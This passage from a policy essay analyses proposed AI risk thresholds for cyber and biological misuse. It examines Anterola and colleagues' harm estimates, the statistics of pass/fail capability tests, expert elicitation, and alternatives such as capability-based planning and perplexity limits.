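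Very few of the inputs come from expert panels. Most are guesses by Anterola and colleagues, who label them as such. They use the step-by-step probabilities from SaferAI's ransomware scenario, which human experts worked on, to show how a chain of steps combines into an overall chance of success of about 8%. They leave that figure out of the $68 billion, in keeping with SaferAI's advice not to base decisions on its exact numbers. It also fits their purpose poorly, because SaferAI's panel considered a ransomware attack, while the network test simulates a different crime with different difficult steps. Anterola and colleagues eventually want to replace their guesses with an IDEA panel's estimates, incident data and audits.

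They also compare a yearly total of $68 billion with SB 53's $1 billion threshold for a single incident. They acknowledge the mismatch and use the legal figure only as a rough marker. About 73% of the total comes from phishing and other common crimes, none of which would come close to $1 billion alone.

The proposed threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures. Developers would have to add safeguards once a model completes the simulated network attack at a rate "distinguishable from zero", with a fixed computing budget and a number of attempts agreed in advance. To prevent one lucky attempt from triggering the threshold, the proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the interval specified, one success in any number of attempts meets that requirement, so it doesn't prevent this. The greater danger is missing a capable model. A model that succeeds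 5% of the time would fail all of ten attempts about 60% of the time, and it would take about 60 attempts to be 95% sure of seeing a success.

Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence in biology to propose a numerical minimum. Cyber researchers can check a model against breach reports and simulated networks, but there are almost no biological attacks to check against. No existing biology test is at once hard enough for current models, accepted across companies and relevant to the whole course of an attack. They therefore describe a threshold that could be used once the evidence exists. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage of an attack, and a simulation would combine their answers. AI would cross the threshold if it raised the chance of success by more than a set ratio, such as 2, "at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios". Only help with the practical stages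 would count, because AI's help with planning is already large and the practical stages are harder.

Read literally, the 90th-percentile rule would apply whenever a tenth of the simulations showed more than a doubling, so a panel that disagreed widely would be more likely to trigger it than one that agreed on a modest increase. This caution may be right, but it gives a developer who dislikes the result a reason to look for a panel whose members agree more.

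This proposal depends on elicitation more than any threshold now in force does, and the estimates it needs don't exist yet. The 2025 survey didn't collect an estimate for each stage, and Righetti's model treats the laboratory work as a single factor.

### Whether estimates should set the limit

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued in 2024 that risk thresholds should have a limited role. As Anterola and colleagues describe their position, expected harm is the natural measure for misuse, and risk models should inform where a developer sets its capability thresholds, but the estimates should not directly determine whether it releases a model. A developer would decide how much risk is acceptable, estimate which ability would bring the risk to that level, and then test for that ability. The threshold would still be easy to test, but it would be based on a stated level of risk.

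Anthropic's trouble with its own wording supports this approach. Once a company finds that its threshold already describes "many models", it has to decide whether the models are dangerous or the description is wrong. If it had written down the risk the threshold was meant to prevent, it could check the description against that risk, and outsiders could check whether a revision lowered the standard. A company that disliked the result could still dispute the estimate, but it would have to do so publicly and give its own number.

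The first argument against letting the estimates decide more directly is that experts disagree widely. Suppose the regulator's limit is 100 additional deaths, and a quarter of a panel puts the increase below 20 while another quarter puts it above 1,000. Whether the panel's estimate exceeds the limit then depends on how the organisers average the answers and whom they invited. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that disputes over where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block action altogether, as they have in climate negotiations. It also notes that a numerical minimum can exclude emerging risks. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out those that it rates below 1 in 100,000 a year or that lie more than two years ahead, and new dangers from AI could easily fall outside such limits.

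Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments prepare abilities that are useful in many possible crises, without first ranking the crises by likelihood. In a pilot, they rated 13 of the 65 government abilities they had listed, and most ways of setting priorities gave nearly the same order. The research team did these ratings itself and wants a large expert panel to do them properly. The approach still needs experts to judge what would help in a given crisis, but that is probably easier than judging how likely the crisis is. It suits a government planning its response better than a company deciding whether to release a model, because the company needs a yes-or-no answer.

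Limits that avoid probabilities can also be hard to agree on. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive and president have proposed shared limits on AI ability across companies, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity can be calculated exactly, but it is much less directly related to any particular harm than a virology test is. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning.

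Estimates are most useful for setting capability thresholds when every plausible value leads to the same decision. For example, Anterola and colleagues' $68 billion estimate for public access falls to about $14 billion at the lowest plausible cost of cybercrime, $100 billion a year, but that is still far above $1 billion. Their result for restricted access is below $1 billion at the central estimate and close to it near the top of the range, so they treat it as unsettled. However, they varied only the cost of cybercrime and the strength of defences, and the uplift from AI remained their own guess.

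The same check would suit the biological estimates. If even the least worried quarter of a panel put the added risk above the limit, a regulator could act without deciding which experts were right. If only the most worried quarter did, the regulator would have to decide how much weight to give a minority that might be correct. Publicly accountable officials should make that decision, because experts chosen for their knowledge of viruses or hacking have no special authority on how much danger others should accept.
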